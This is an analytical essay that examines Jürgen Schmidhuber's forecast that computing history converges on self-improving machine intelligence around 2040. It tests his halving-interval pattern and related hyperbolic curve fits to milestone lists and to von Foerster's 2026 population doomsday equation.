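# Is the history of computing converging on self-improving machine intelligence?

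## The claim that computing history is converging

In 2003 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber observed that the great breakthroughs in the history of computing seemed to come at intervals each about half as long as the one before. If the pattern holds, the intervals shrink to nothing around 2040. Schmidhuber calls that date the Omega point, a term he took from the French Jesuit and palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. Other writers call something similar the technological singularity. Schmidhuber combined the pattern with the growth of computing power and a new body of theory about machines that can solve any problem in a very wide class and even rewrite their own programs. Together, these amount to an argument that the history of computing leads to self-improving machine intelligence, and that many people now alive will see it.

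### The claim in 2003, 2006 and 2012

The claim began in the conclusion of Schmidhuber's *The New AI* (2003), which is mostly a technical survey of optimal prediction and search. There he asks how long these ideas will take to have their full effect, and offers "a very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". He lists four great moments, from Pascal's mechanical calculator to the World Wide Web, that lie roughly two centuries, one century and half a century apart. Since each gap is about half the previous one, he says optimists should expect another radical change by 2015, followed by ever faster revolutions ending around 2040. He is confident that the 2015 upheaval, "if any", will involve universal learning algorithms.

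Schmidhuber gave the guess more prominence in 2006, opening *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* with the halving pattern. Where he had earlier written that "optimists" should expect the next change by 2015, he now wrote that "we" should. He puts the Omega point between 2030 and 2040 in the introduction and around 2040 near the end. He also extends the pattern over 40,000 years of human history, counting back from the Omega point by 2⁹ lifetimes of 80 years, then 2⁸, and so on. This longer series cannot confirm the date, because he assumes 2040 at the start and measures everything from there. He still had doubts, and he ends the abstract by asking whether the whole impression comes from the way people remember the past.

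Schmidhuber (2012) kept that question in an updated version but changed some of the numbers. He put the growth of computing power at a factor of 100 to 1,000 per decade, where he had earlier written roughly 1,000. He now expected the next radical change before 2020, and he phrased the convergence around 2040 as a question. He did not move the 2040 date, which is a little odd, because if the interval after the Web lasted 30 years instead of 25, and each later one were still half its predecessor, the series would end in 2050. In a 2023 magazine interview, *AI and the (Really) Big Picture*, he extended the pattern back to the Big Bang and still had history converging "in the year 2040 or so".

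### What holds the argument up

The record of breakthroughs supplies only the date. The shrinking gaps between the calculator, the programmable computer and the Web don't indicate what comes next, so a reader could accept the pattern and still expect it to end in something other than machine intelligence.

Schmidhuber uses the growth of computing power to argue that intelligence is the likely point of convergence. In 2006 he assumed a thousandfold gain per decade, or a doubling every year. At that rate, some computers would match a human brain in raw power by 2015, and single machines would approach the power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040. This forecast depended on the continuation of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Even if the assumed rate holds, the timeline is tight. Going from one brain to eight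 billion requires a factor of nearly 10¹⁰, which takes about 33 years at a thousandfold per decade, from 2015 to 2048. At his later, lower estimate of a hundredfold per decade, it takes about 50 years.

However, a fast machine does nothing intelligent without the right program. Schmidhuber wants theory to fill this gap, and three ideas matter here.

A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given the right program. Alan Turing described such a machine in 1936, and an ordinary laptop is one, apart from its limited memory. Universality does not determine how long a computation takes or where the program comes from.

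General intelligence, in this literature, means the ability to reach goals in many unfamiliar environments. Schmidhuber makes it exact by imagining a robot that lives for T time steps and receives an observation and a numerical reward at each one. At step t the robot tries to maximise

u(t) = E[ r(t+1) + r(t+2) + … + r(T) | h(t) ],

which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life, given its history h(t) of observations, actions and rewards so far. The generality lies in the expectation E. The robot does not know which probabilities govern its world, and the theory allows any that a computer program could calculate.

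Self-improvement means that a program changes its own code to better achieve this aim, and it can also change the part of itself that looks for changes. Schmidhuber's design for such a program, the Gödel machine, makes a change only after proving that the change is useful.

These results gave AI, which had mostly relied on rules of thumb, a mathematical account of the best possible problem solver. But Schmidhuber conceded in 2006 that the universal methods were not yet feasible and that nobody had built a practical Gödel machine. Much of his paper covers recurrent neural networks, which have feedback connections and could already learn modest tasks in speech recognition and robot control. The theory shows that there is an optimum to aim for, but his confidence that software will keep pace with hardware remains a forecast.

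The 2012 volume includes two replies to Schmidhuber's chapter. In one, Selmer Bringsjord, Alexander Bringsjord and Paul Bello argue that the Omega point does not follow from any of his evidence. They say that faster computers do not supply the necessary programs, that winning prizes for reading handwriting does not lead to conversation or consciousness, and that a pattern in past intervals need not continue, especially when Schmidhuber has picked the advances that suit his own kind of AI. Some of their examples are now out of date. They described automatic programming as "wholly and embarrassingly stalled" and named Apple's Siri as the best conversational AI, but language models now routinely write working programs and hold long conversations. Their logical point still holds, since AI's progress does not show that it advanced because of, or in step with, a series of halving intervals.

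Aaron Sloman, a British philosopher and AI researcher, objected to the definition of the problem. He thought a robot that receives a list of numbers at each clock tick was very different from one that must look at a picture of a crane and build it out of Meccano, where the relevant parts and relations keep changing. He saw no reason to think that success at the first task would close the gap between machines and squirrels, nest-building birds or toddlers. His objection bears on what "general" means in the theorems, which cover every computable environment in theory but provide little information about how hard any real one is.

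### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

The claim of convergence depends on hyperbolic growth, which is easy to confuse with the milder exponential kind. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and reach 2 after ten years. The first grows linearly, adding 1 every ten years. The second grows exponentially, doubling every ten years. The third grows hyperbolically. Its first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on.

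| Year | Linear: 1 + t/10 | Exponential: 2^(t/10) | Hyperbolic: 20/(20 − t) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 15 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 17.5 | 2.75 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 19 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 20 |
| 19.9 | 2.99 | 3.97 | 200 |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | no finite value |
| 30 | 4 | 8 | no meaning |

Someone who measured only in years 0 and 10 could not tell the linear, exponential and hyperbolic cases apart. They differ in how the speed of growth depends on the current amount. In linear growth, the speed is constant. In exponential growth, twice the amount means twice the speed, so every doubling takes equally long and the quantity is finite on every date. In this hyperbolic case, twice the amount means four times the speed, so each doubling takes half as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

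Infinitely many intervals can fit into a finite time. Suppose each interval is half as long as the one before, so that their total is S = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … Half of S is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting this from S leaves S/2 = 1, so S = 2. The first four running totals are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and each falls short of 2 by the length of the interval just added.

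The Omega point therefore lies as far beyond the latest event as that event lies beyond the one before. Schmidhuber dates the programmable computer to around 1940 and the Web to 1990, fifty years apart, which puts the Omega point another fifty years on, in 2040. The date is sensitive to the ratio. If each interval were 60 per cent of the last, the Omega point would fall in 2065, and at 40 per cent it would have fallen in 2023.

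If the pattern continued, the intervals after 1990 would be 25 years, 12.5, 6.25 and so on, and the tenth would be about 18 days. It is hard to see how an invention comparable to the Web could appear, spread and make room for its successor in 18 days, at least with people doing the inventing. When a formula goes to infinity on a certain date, something in it usually stops being true before then, so the Omega point is better read as the latest date by which the pattern has to break.

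Schmidhuber, like many writers, says events have sped up "exponentially". The intervals do shrink exponentially from one event to the next, since each is half as long as the one before, but the word is misleading about how the rate of events grows over calendar time. At any event, the wait for the next one is half the time left until the Omega point. With 100 years left, events come at a rate of one per 50 years; with 50 left, one per 25; with 10 left, one per five. The rate is 2 divided by the time remaining, which is hyperbolic growth.

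Intervals can shrink towards zero without converging on a date. Take gaps of 200 years, then 200/2, 200/3, 200/4 and so on. Their sum has no limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, the next four fractions also add up to more than a half, then the next eight, and so on. The total number of events doubles in a roughly constant time, which is exponential growth. The first three gaps are 200, 100 and 67 years, while in Schmidhuber's pattern they are 200, 100 and 50. With only three gaps to go on, the choice between a finite end and no end depends entirely on whether the third gap was nearer 50 years or 67.

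### Where the idea came from

Writers on this subject often conflate three claims: that change is fast, that it is accelerating, and that it is accelerating towards a finite date. A high but steady rate of invention is enough for the first claim, and exponential growth is enough for the second. The third requires something like hyperbolic growth, where the curve goes to infinity at that date.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through a sentence that goes from describing acceleration to suggesting an endpoint. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and colleague, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled their conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, "which gives the appearance of approaching some essential singularity" in human history,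 beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, so we can't tell from it which of the two men chose the word. Schmidhuber credits the idea to Ulam.

The British statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause for this convergence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design even better machines.

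The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) gave the word "singularity" its present sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He thought von Neumann had used it for normal progress. For Vinge, its essence is the creation of greater than human intelligence, and he wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. Unlike Schmidhuber's date, this estimate does not require any curve to become infinite. Vinge based it largely on the trend in computer hardware, and ordinary exponential growth reaches any fixed threshold, such as the power of a human brain, at a definite time. He also wrote that if the singularity did not happen, hardware gains would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work that sustained them.

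In *ROBOT*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) plotted the computing power per dollar of 150 computers from 1900 to 1997 under the heading "Faster than exponential growth in computing power". Power per dollar rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940, a millionfold from 1940 to 1980, and then a thousandfold per decade, so the doubling time fell from about four years to two to one. Such growth need not become infinite at any particular date. If the doubling time halves every forty years, it never reaches zero, and the curve stays finite.

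Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, turned such observations into a general law, the law of accelerating returns. It holds that evolutionary processes, among which he counts technology, speed up because each stage uses the products of the last to build the next. A speaker at an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000) used this reasoning to argue that technology evolves at least a million times faster than *Homo sapiens*. The evidence was that the first million instructions per second for a thousand dollars took ninety years to achieve, while by 2000 engineers were adding as much every day. But exponential growth with a constant doubling time of 18 months goes from the first such unit to one more every day in about 14 years. Such figures therefore support acceleration but not an Omega point, which would require the doubling time to keep shrinking as the date approached.

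## Computing breakthroughs at halving intervals

Schmidhuber gets the year 2040 from four entries in the history of computing. That date depends heavily on what he chose to count and how he dated each entry.

### The four events

The series starts in 1623, when Wilhelm Schickard built a geared calculator that did simple arithmetic. Blaise Pascal and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz built better ones later in the century. *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (Schmidhuber, 2022) also mentions much older machines, including the Antikythera mechanism, a Greek astronomical clock more than 2,000 years old, and a ninth-century flute-playing automaton from Baghdad that may have been the first machine with a stored program. According to Schmidhuber, the machines of the 1600s were new because they computed answers from data that a user entered.

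Two centuries later, between 1834 and 1840, the English mathematician Charles Babbage worked out the idea of a general-purpose computer that follows a program. He never managed to build it. Since about 1800, Joseph-Marie Jacquard and others in France had been making looms that followed programs on punched cards, but these looms could not calculate.

The entry for 1931 to 1941 starts with the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he found a way to write statements and proofs as whole numbers, and used it to show that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Turing recast this work in 1936 in terms of an imaginary machine. In 1941 the German engineer Konrad Zuse completed the Z3, the first working general-purpose programmable computer, which did about one addition a second. In the 2012 version, Schmidhuber added the transistor to this entry, since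 Julius Lilienfeld had invented it in the late 1920s.

The last entry is the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee created in 1990 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Schmidhuber leaves out everything between 1941 and 1990. Engineers replaced relays with vacuum tubes, tubes with transistors, and single transistors with chips, but he regards this as fairly predictable progress that caused no upheaval.

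The list mixes different kinds of achievement. Schickard and Zuse built machines, while Babbage had a design, Gödel had a theorem, and Berners-Lee had a service that ran on other people's machines. This matters because an idea can come long before a working version, as Babbage's did by a century. If only working machines and systems counted, the list would run 1623, 1941, 1990, with gaps of 318 and 49 years. The second gap is less than a sixth of the first, and if the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, the series would have ended by 1999.

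### From three gaps to one date

The gaps are roughly 200, 100 and 50 years. If they keep halving, further breakthroughs would come in 2015, mid-2027, late 2033 and late 2036, with the dates converging on 2040.

Once Schmidhuber has fixed the ratio at one half, Schickard and Babbage drop out of the calculation. Their dates only help to justify the ratio, and they don't pin it down very well. An alternative is to let the record set the ratio. Call the last gap b and the one before it a. If every later gap shrinks by the same ratio q = b/a, the time left after the latest event is

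b(q + q² + q³ + …) = bq/(1 − q) = b²/(a − b).

The table applies both methods to dates within the ranges that Schmidhuber gives.

| Dates for Babbage and for Gödel–Zuse | Gaps (years) | Ratios | End date if gaps halve | End date from last two gaps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1834, 1941 | 211, 107, 49 | 0.51, 0.46 | 2039 | 2031 |
| 1840, 1941 | 217, 101, 49 | 0.47, 0.49 | 2039 | 2036 |
| 1837, 1936 | 214, 99, 54 | 0.46, 0.55 | 2044 | 2055 |
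| 1834, 1931 | 211, 97, 59 | 0.46, 0.61 | 2049 | 2082 |
| 1840, 1931 | 217, 91, 59 | 0.42, 0.65 | 2049 | 2099 |

Every row uses his events and dates. The end date looks fairly stable with the ratio fixed at a half, falling between 2039 and 2049, but it ranges from 2031 to 2099 when the ratio is taken from the last two gaps. The wider range comes from the a − b in the denominator. As the last gap gets closer in length to the one before, the end date quickly moves later, and if the two gaps are equal there is no end date.

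The year 2040 fits best if the third entry means Zuse's computer. But in a conference talk, *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, Schmidhuber (2006) argued that AI began with Gödel's 1931 paper. With that date, the last gap is 59 years and the halving rule gives 2049. The nine-year difference would hardly matter to the larger claim. A more serious problem is that three gaps give only two ratios, and two ratios somewhere near a half are weak evidence for a law.

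### Adding and swapping events

Changing the events has a larger effect than changing the dates. The next table is based on the midpoints of Schmidhuber's ranges, 1837 and 1936, and on the assumption that each future gap is half the one before.

| List | Gaps (years) | End date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The original four events | 214, 99, 54 | 2044 |
| Jacquard's loom (1800) in place of Babbage | 177, 136, 54 | 2044 |
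| Stored-program computer (1948) in place of Gödel–Zuse | 214, 111, 42 | 2032 |
| Microprocessor (1971) added | 214, 99, 35, 19 | 2009 |
| Stored-program computer, integrated circuit (1959) and microprocessor added | 214, 99, 12, 11, 12, 19 | no halving |
| Deep learning (2012) in place of the Web | 214, 99, 76 | 2088 |
| Deep learning (2012) added | 214, 99, 54, 22 | 2034 |
| ChatGPT (2022) added | 214, 99, 54, 32 | 2054 |
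| Deep learning and ChatGPT added | 214, 99, 54, 22, 10 | 2032 |

The microprocessor is a reasonable choice because it put a whole processor on one chip and made cheap personal computers possible, and without those the Web would have had few users. If it is added, the intervals between breakthroughs still shrink fairly regularly, but the series should have ended in 2009.

The stored-program computer also has a good claim to be on the list. Zuse's machine could follow different programs, but in 1948 a team in Manchester built a computer that kept its program and data in the same electronic memory, as nearly all computers now do. If the list includes that machine, the integrated circuit and the microprocessor, the gaps between breakthroughs from 1936 onwards are 12, 11, 12 and 19 years, so the breakthroughs don't speed up over those five decades.

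Events after 1990 fit the pattern better. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took off around 2012, 22 years after the Web, and ChatGPT followed ten years later. Someone who already believed in halving could take both as confirmation and expect the next breakthrough in 2027. But if only ChatGPT compares with the Web in its effect on ordinary life, the gap is 32 years and the end date is 2054.

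The series can also be extended backwards, but a long history offers so many candidates that some will fall near any date the pattern requires. The gap before the 214-year one should be about 428 years, which puts the earlier breakthrough around 1195. The engineer al-Jazari had a programmable drum machine in 1206, but the Baghdad flute player was also programmable and came more than three centuries earlier.

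### How the forecast changed

In 2003 Schmidhuber expected the revolution of 2015 to combine universal learning algorithms with a Gödel machine-like search for better programs. He thought this revolution might lay the foundation for all the faster ones to follow.

Schmidhuber kept the date of 2015 in his 2006 paper, but in his conference talk that July he put the next step "around 2020". The dates come from different scales. The computing list runs forward from the Web in 1990, so the next event falls 25 years later, in 2015. His longer list of human history runs back from 2040 in fractions of an 80-year lifetime, so its last steps fall 40, 20 and 10 years earlier, in 2000, 2020 and 2030. His 2012 phrase, "before 2020", fits the longer list better than the computing list. The different scales probably explain how he could delay the next breakthrough without delaying the 2040 endpoint.

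He also kept lowering the assumed growth in computing power. In 2006 he assumed a factor of 1,000 per decade, and in 2012 a factor of 100 to 1,000. By 2022 he assumed that the cost of computing fell tenfold every five years, or a factor of 100 per decade. Over the 25 years from the Web to 2015, the highest of these rates gives about 300 times as much growth as the lowest.

The 2022 history also includes the series going back to the Big Bang, which Schmidhuber says he found in 2014. It starts 13.8 billion years ago and divides the time remaining until 2040 by four at each step. The last steps fall about 200, 50 and 13 years before 2040. Schmidhuber links them to the industrial revolution of the mid-nineteenth century, the events around 1990, and the time around 2030, when, he says, many people expect cheap AIs to have the power of a human brain.

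A series that divides by four skips every second step of one that divides by two. The later series therefore has no step at 2015, 25 years before the end, and does not need anything to have happened then. It also has no step at 100 years before the end, so it leaves out Gödel, Turing and Zuse. Its entry for the mid-nineteenth century covers steam engines, the telephone, fertiliser and the germ theory of disease, but not Babbage. Schmidhuber found this series before the 2015 deadline had passed, so he can't have designed it to excuse a missed forecast. But it does not confirm the computing list, because it keeps the Web and the year 2040 and drops most of the rest.

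The mechanism he expected also changed. In the 2006 talk, he asked whether practical versions of the Gödel machine would set off runaway self-improvement around 2030. His 2022 account, which no longer included proof search, described AIs that invent their own goals and learn how to learn, and that would quickly improve themselves after 2040.

### What arrived between 2012 and 2026

AI did change radically around the dates Schmidhuber gave. In 2011 a neural network from his own laboratory won a traffic-sign recognition contest with an error rate of 0.56 per cent, against an average of 1.16 per cent for people. In 2012 a University of Toronto network won the best-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the field switched to deep learning. A Google DeepMind program beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer,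 the network design behind today's language models, and in 2022 the release of ChatGPT brought such models to the public.

Schmidhuber deserves only a little credit for the timing. He never stated how large a change had to be to count, and with a window of several years, the prediction would have been difficult to get wrong. It is also unclear whether to date a breakthrough from its creation or from its wide use. His list dates the Web from its creation, when almost nobody had used it, and by that standard the transformer is perhaps the best candidate. It came 27 years after the Web, which is too late for "by 2015" but in time for "before 2020".

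Schmidhuber's own history of AI makes even this difficult. He dates the first working deep learning algorithms to 1965 and traces the modern kind to work at his laboratory in Munich in 1990 and 1991, including an early relative of the transformer. Other researchers dispute how much credit this work deserves. But if he is right, the main ideas of modern AI belong with the Web in the entry for 1990, and the place reserved for 2015 or 2020 is empty. The 2022 series lists nothing between 1990 and about 2030.

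He was more clearly wrong about the kind of breakthrough. In 2003 he thought the time had come for optimal search among programs, rather than what he called the "limited space of reactive mappings" of feedforward neural networks, in which signals pass from input to output without loops. In this kind of search, a machine tries many candidate programs on a problem. Each candidate's share of the running time is no larger than its prior probability, which keeps unlikely programs from holding up the rest. The machine also reuses successful code on later problems. A Gödel machine would also need a proof before each change to itself.

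Deep learning involves no such proof. An engineer chooses the structure of a network, runs examples through it and measures the error. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the strength of each connection to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Nothing guarantees that the resulting network is the best, or that a given adjustment will help with new examples. The method succeeded largely because data and computing power had become plentiful. In 2012 Schmidhuber himself gave much of the credit for his contest wins to graphics processors, which were about 100 times faster than ordinary processors for this work.

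Schmidhuber had championed neural networks all along, however, especially recurrent ones, which can remember earlier inputs. In 1997, he and Sepp Hochreiter had published the most successful recurrent design, long short-term memory (LSTM). OpenAI later used it in a robot hand and in a system that beat human experts at the video game Dota 2, and DeepMind used it to beat a professional at StarCraft. Schmidhuber also saw a recurrent network's connection strengths as a kind of program, so to him, training the network was already a search among programs. He can fairly say that he backed the right family of methods, although his forecast named a different family that he also backed.

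Even within neural networks, he misjudged one important point. In 2006 Schmidhuber argued that systems which read a fixed window of input were bound to fail on connections longer than the window, and that a large window would need an unacceptable number of adjustable values. Transformers read a fixed window, which can now hold hundreds of thousands of words, and they avoid the second problem by using the same values at every position. In his favour, a language model feeds each word it produces back into its input, which restores some of the recurrence he thought essential.

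In the 2006 talk, Schmidhuber also made a broader prediction about how AI research would develop. He thought heuristics, or rules of thumb that happen to work, would not last, because better ones would replace them the next year. Theorems last forever, so he expected mathematical proofs of optimality to become increasingly important and a different kind of researcher to drive progress. But over the following twenty years, the largest gains came from methods that worked far better than anyone could prove they should. In *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), he acknowledged that mathematically optimal AIs were still not practical and that practical AI used "suboptimal, limited" techniques such as neural networks. He kept that passage when he revised the text in December 2025, and added a claim that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that learned by trial and error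 to reason in writing, uses elements of his own designs from 2015 and 2018.

One of Schmidhuber's forecasts from the same 2006 talk looks close to right, and perhaps a little cautious. He said that by 2031 there would be "rather general" problem solvers, better than most or all people in many commercially important fields, though short of the universal problem solvers of his theory. In late 2026, AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. He called the prediction trivial because so many experts would agree with it, and he based it on faster hardware and steady progress in learning algorithms, not on the halving pattern.

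### Did he pick the events to suit his own AI?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello charge that Schmidhuber picked his advances to suit himself, and they cite Watson as a counterexample. Watson is the IBM system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. They consider it the greatest AI achievement of the new millennium and say its approach appears nowhere in the work that Schmidhuber admires. They argue that human thought consists of reasoning with propositions, which networks that process numbers do not do.

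This complaint seems unfair when applied to the four computing events. None of them is a neural network, and apart from the emphasis on Gödel, little in the list favours one school of AI over another. A supporter of logic-based AI could accept the whole list, and might be especially pleased to see Gödel there.

The charge is stronger against Schmidhuber's longer lists. In 2006 and 2012 he included the mathematical theory of universal AI, much of which came from his own laboratory, among the events of the most recent period, though he asked whether anyone would later consider it a milestone. In 2022 his entry for 1990 included a long account of his group's work in Munich.

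A stronger version of the objection concerns what Schmidhuber left out of the computing list. The pattern requires that nothing important happened between 1941 and 1990, and his reason is that progress in those years was predictable. He has a point, since a transistor does the same job as a relay, only faster, and the stored-program computer put into practice ideas that Turing had published in 1936. But the same test would count against events he kept. Zuse's computer carried out a plan that Babbage had made a century earlier, and the Web combined the internet with hypertext, both of which were already decades old. Schmidhuber does point out that very few people in 1985 foresaw the Web, but probably few people in 1935 foresaw the microprocessor either.

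Being free to choose the dates makes such a pattern much easier to find. If two dates were picked at random between 1623 and 1990, the chance that each gap would be between 40 and 60 per cent of the one before is about 1 in 134, so the pattern would be surprising if nobody had chosen the dates. But the 2022 history names well over a dozen inventions and theorems from those years, and even twelve candidates make 66 possible pairs. If the twelve were scattered at random, they would contain about 0.5 matching pairs on average, and someone free to choose would have a fair chance of finding one. This figure is only a rough guide because the real candidates cluster in the twentieth century.

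Schmidhuber's best defense is that he published the list in 2003 and made a prediction from it, but he didn't say what would count as a success. If he had, this would be a good answer, because he couldn't choose future events to fit the pattern as he could past ones. Without a criterion for success, even his critics' example can serve as evidence for him. Watson won its contest 21 years after the creation of the Web, well before 2020, and adding it to the list as the next breakthrough would give an end date of 2032.

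## Curves fitted to longer lists of milestones

Schmidhuber's four computing events yield only two ratios. Other writers have compiled much longer lists of milestones, from the formation of the galaxy to the Internet, and one short formula fits them very well. The formula becomes infinite in the late 2020s, more than ten years before Schmidhuber's Omega point, and it implies about four new milestones between the mid-1990s and late 2026.

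### From a list to a curve

Dividing one by the number of years from each event to the next turns a list of milestones into a curve of rates. One well-known list puts the industrial revolution in 1775 and modern physics in 1900. The gap is 125 years, so the rate around 1775 was 1/125, or 0.008 milestones per year. The rates rise steeply towards the present. The last event has no rate because the next one has not happened yet.

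The next step is to look for a formula of the form

y = C/(t* − t),

where y is the rate at time t, C is a constant, and t* is the date at which the rate becomes infinite. A more general version raises t* − t to a power β. Taking logarithms turns that version into a straight line, log y = log C − β log(t* − t), so an analyst can try many values of t* and keep the one that brings the points closest to a line. The slope then gives β and the height gives C.

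Ray Kurzweil made such lists famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but he plotted the time to the next event instead of the rate of events, and called the pattern exponential. One of his charts used 27 milestones from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster based in Switzerland. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled 20 milestones, starting with the origin of life, and plotted their rate in 2003. The Russian social scientist Andrey Korotayev fitted the same formula to both lists in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018).

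| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Events | 27 | 20 |
| First event | Milky Way, 10 billion years ago | Life, 4 billion years ago |
| t* | 2029 | 2027 |
| Exponent β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Constant C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation the formula accounts for, so a value of 1 is a perfect fit. Since both exponents are close to 1, Korotayev drops them and keeps the simple hyperbola.

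He was sceptical at first and had many complaints about how both men chose, described and dated their milestones. The agreement between the two fits changed his mind. Modis had used only Western works published in English. Panov had used 30 works, none of which Modis used: 18 were Russian, nine were translations into Russian and three were in English. Neither man knew of the other's work, and Panov first read Modis's paper in March 2018, when Korotayev sent it to him. The lists also contain quite different milestones, especially between the Cambrian explosion of animal life and the appearance of modern humans.

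The two lists are only partly independent. Both men were looking for the major turning points in the same history, and both included agriculture, writing, the philosophers of the first millennium BC, the printing press and steam power. Modis's procedure also contributed to the pattern he found. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he pooled 302 dates from 13 sources, among them Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and a list by the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer. He then sorted the dates into time buckets that grow wider the further back they lie, choosing the widths so that each bucket contained one cluster. If every bucket is about twice as wide as the one after it, the milestones will lie about twice as far back at each step, and the gaps between them will be roughly proportional to their age, which is what an exponent of 1 means. Panov did not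 sort his events this way, although selective memory could have a similar effect on a list compiled by hand.

The choice of starting point matters too. Modis began with the Big Bang, which Kurzweil dropped. Korotayev's *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024) found that cosmic development slowed down for a few billion years after the Big Bang. This fits badly with Schmidhuber's longest series, in which one acceleration runs through all 13.8 billion years.

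### Why a constant of 2 means halving

The constant C links these fits to Schmidhuber's pattern. In a halving series, an event x years before t* is followed by the next x/2 years later, so the rate is 2/x and C is 2.

More generally, suppose each gap is a fraction q of the one before. The time left until t* then shrinks by the same fraction at every event, the gap after an event is (1 − q)x, and

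C = 1/(1 − q).

For Modis's list, C = 2.054 gives q = 0.51, which is very close to halving. Panov's list is further from halving than its fitted constant suggests. Panov calculated that each phase lasted 2.67 times as long as the next, which makes q about 0.37 and C about 1.6. Korotayev's higher figure of 1.886 comes with an exponent of 1.01, and the extra 0.01 matters over such long periods. A billion raised to the power 0.01 is about 1.23, so a billion years before t* the fitted rate is the same as if the exponent were 1 and C were about 1.5.

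C depends heavily on how finely a list divides history. Removing every second event from a perfect halving list would leave gaps that are each a quarter as long as the one before, which would lower C from 2 to 1.33 without changing t*. Schmidhuber's series from the Big Bang, which divides the remaining time by four at each step, has this value. C also depends on the point in each gap to which the rate is assigned. Korotayev mentions in a footnote that C is closer to 1 for Panov's list if each rate is assigned to the middle of its gap instead of the start. With exact halving, that change would lower C from 2 to 1.5.

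The two constants near 2 show that Modis and Panov chose a similar level of detail. The exponent is more interesting because it means the gaps shrink by roughly the same proportion whether they last a billion years or a century.

### How much the fit can show

An R² of 0.999 indicates a very close fit. The table compares some actual gaps between milestones in Modis's list with the gaps that Korotayev's simplified formula gives.

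| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Years by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Wheel and writing | 4,907 | 2,470 | 2,403 |
| Renaissance and printing | 539 | 314 | 277 |
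| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, cars, aeroplanes | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |

The formula is typically off by about a fifth, and the gap after the first stone tools is about 50 per cent longer than it predicts. R² is still high because the rates vary by a factor of more than 100 million, so an error of a fifth is tiny by comparison. The formula describes the list's overall shape well but would be poor at predicting any particular event.

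It is an even weaker guide to the end date. Moving t* from 2029 to 2129 would lengthen the predicted gap after agriculture by less than one per cent, because a century is small compared with 11,000 years, but it would lengthen the gap after 1950 from 38 years to 87. Nearly all the information about t* therefore comes from the last few entries, as it did with Schmidhuber's four events.

Modis largely supplied those last entries himself. Of his 12 outside sources, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and it put everything from the spread of modern science to space probes into a single entry dated "now". Modis added his own list partly to fill this gap. Korotayev also noticed that some of the dates seem to count back from a few years before 2000, although Modis says he took 2000 as the present. An error of a few years is negligible for milestones millions of years old, but for the most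 recent ones it could move t* noticeably.

### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

The same formula had already been through a long public test, with world population in place of the rate of milestones. In *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, the Austrian-American physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot (1960) fitted a hyperbola to 24 estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years. Their equation was

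N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people alive in year t. The decimal 2026.87 falls in mid-November 2026. According to the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, whom Gibbs (2026) interviewed for *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The paper's own margin of error was five and a half years either way.

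In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms writes the same model as a law of growth, dN/dt = aN^(1+k), with k close to 1. When k is exactly 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast per head. The usual explanation is that more people produce more inventors, whose inventions keep still more people alive. MacEachern (2026) explains in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster similarly thought runaway growth was possible because humans, unlike other species, could organise themselves to escape famine and disease.

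The formula did well for decades. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The next table compares rounded United Nations estimates with the original equation and the simpler version Korotayev uses, 215 billion/(2027 − t).

| Year | Original equation (billions) | Korotayev's version (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
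| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
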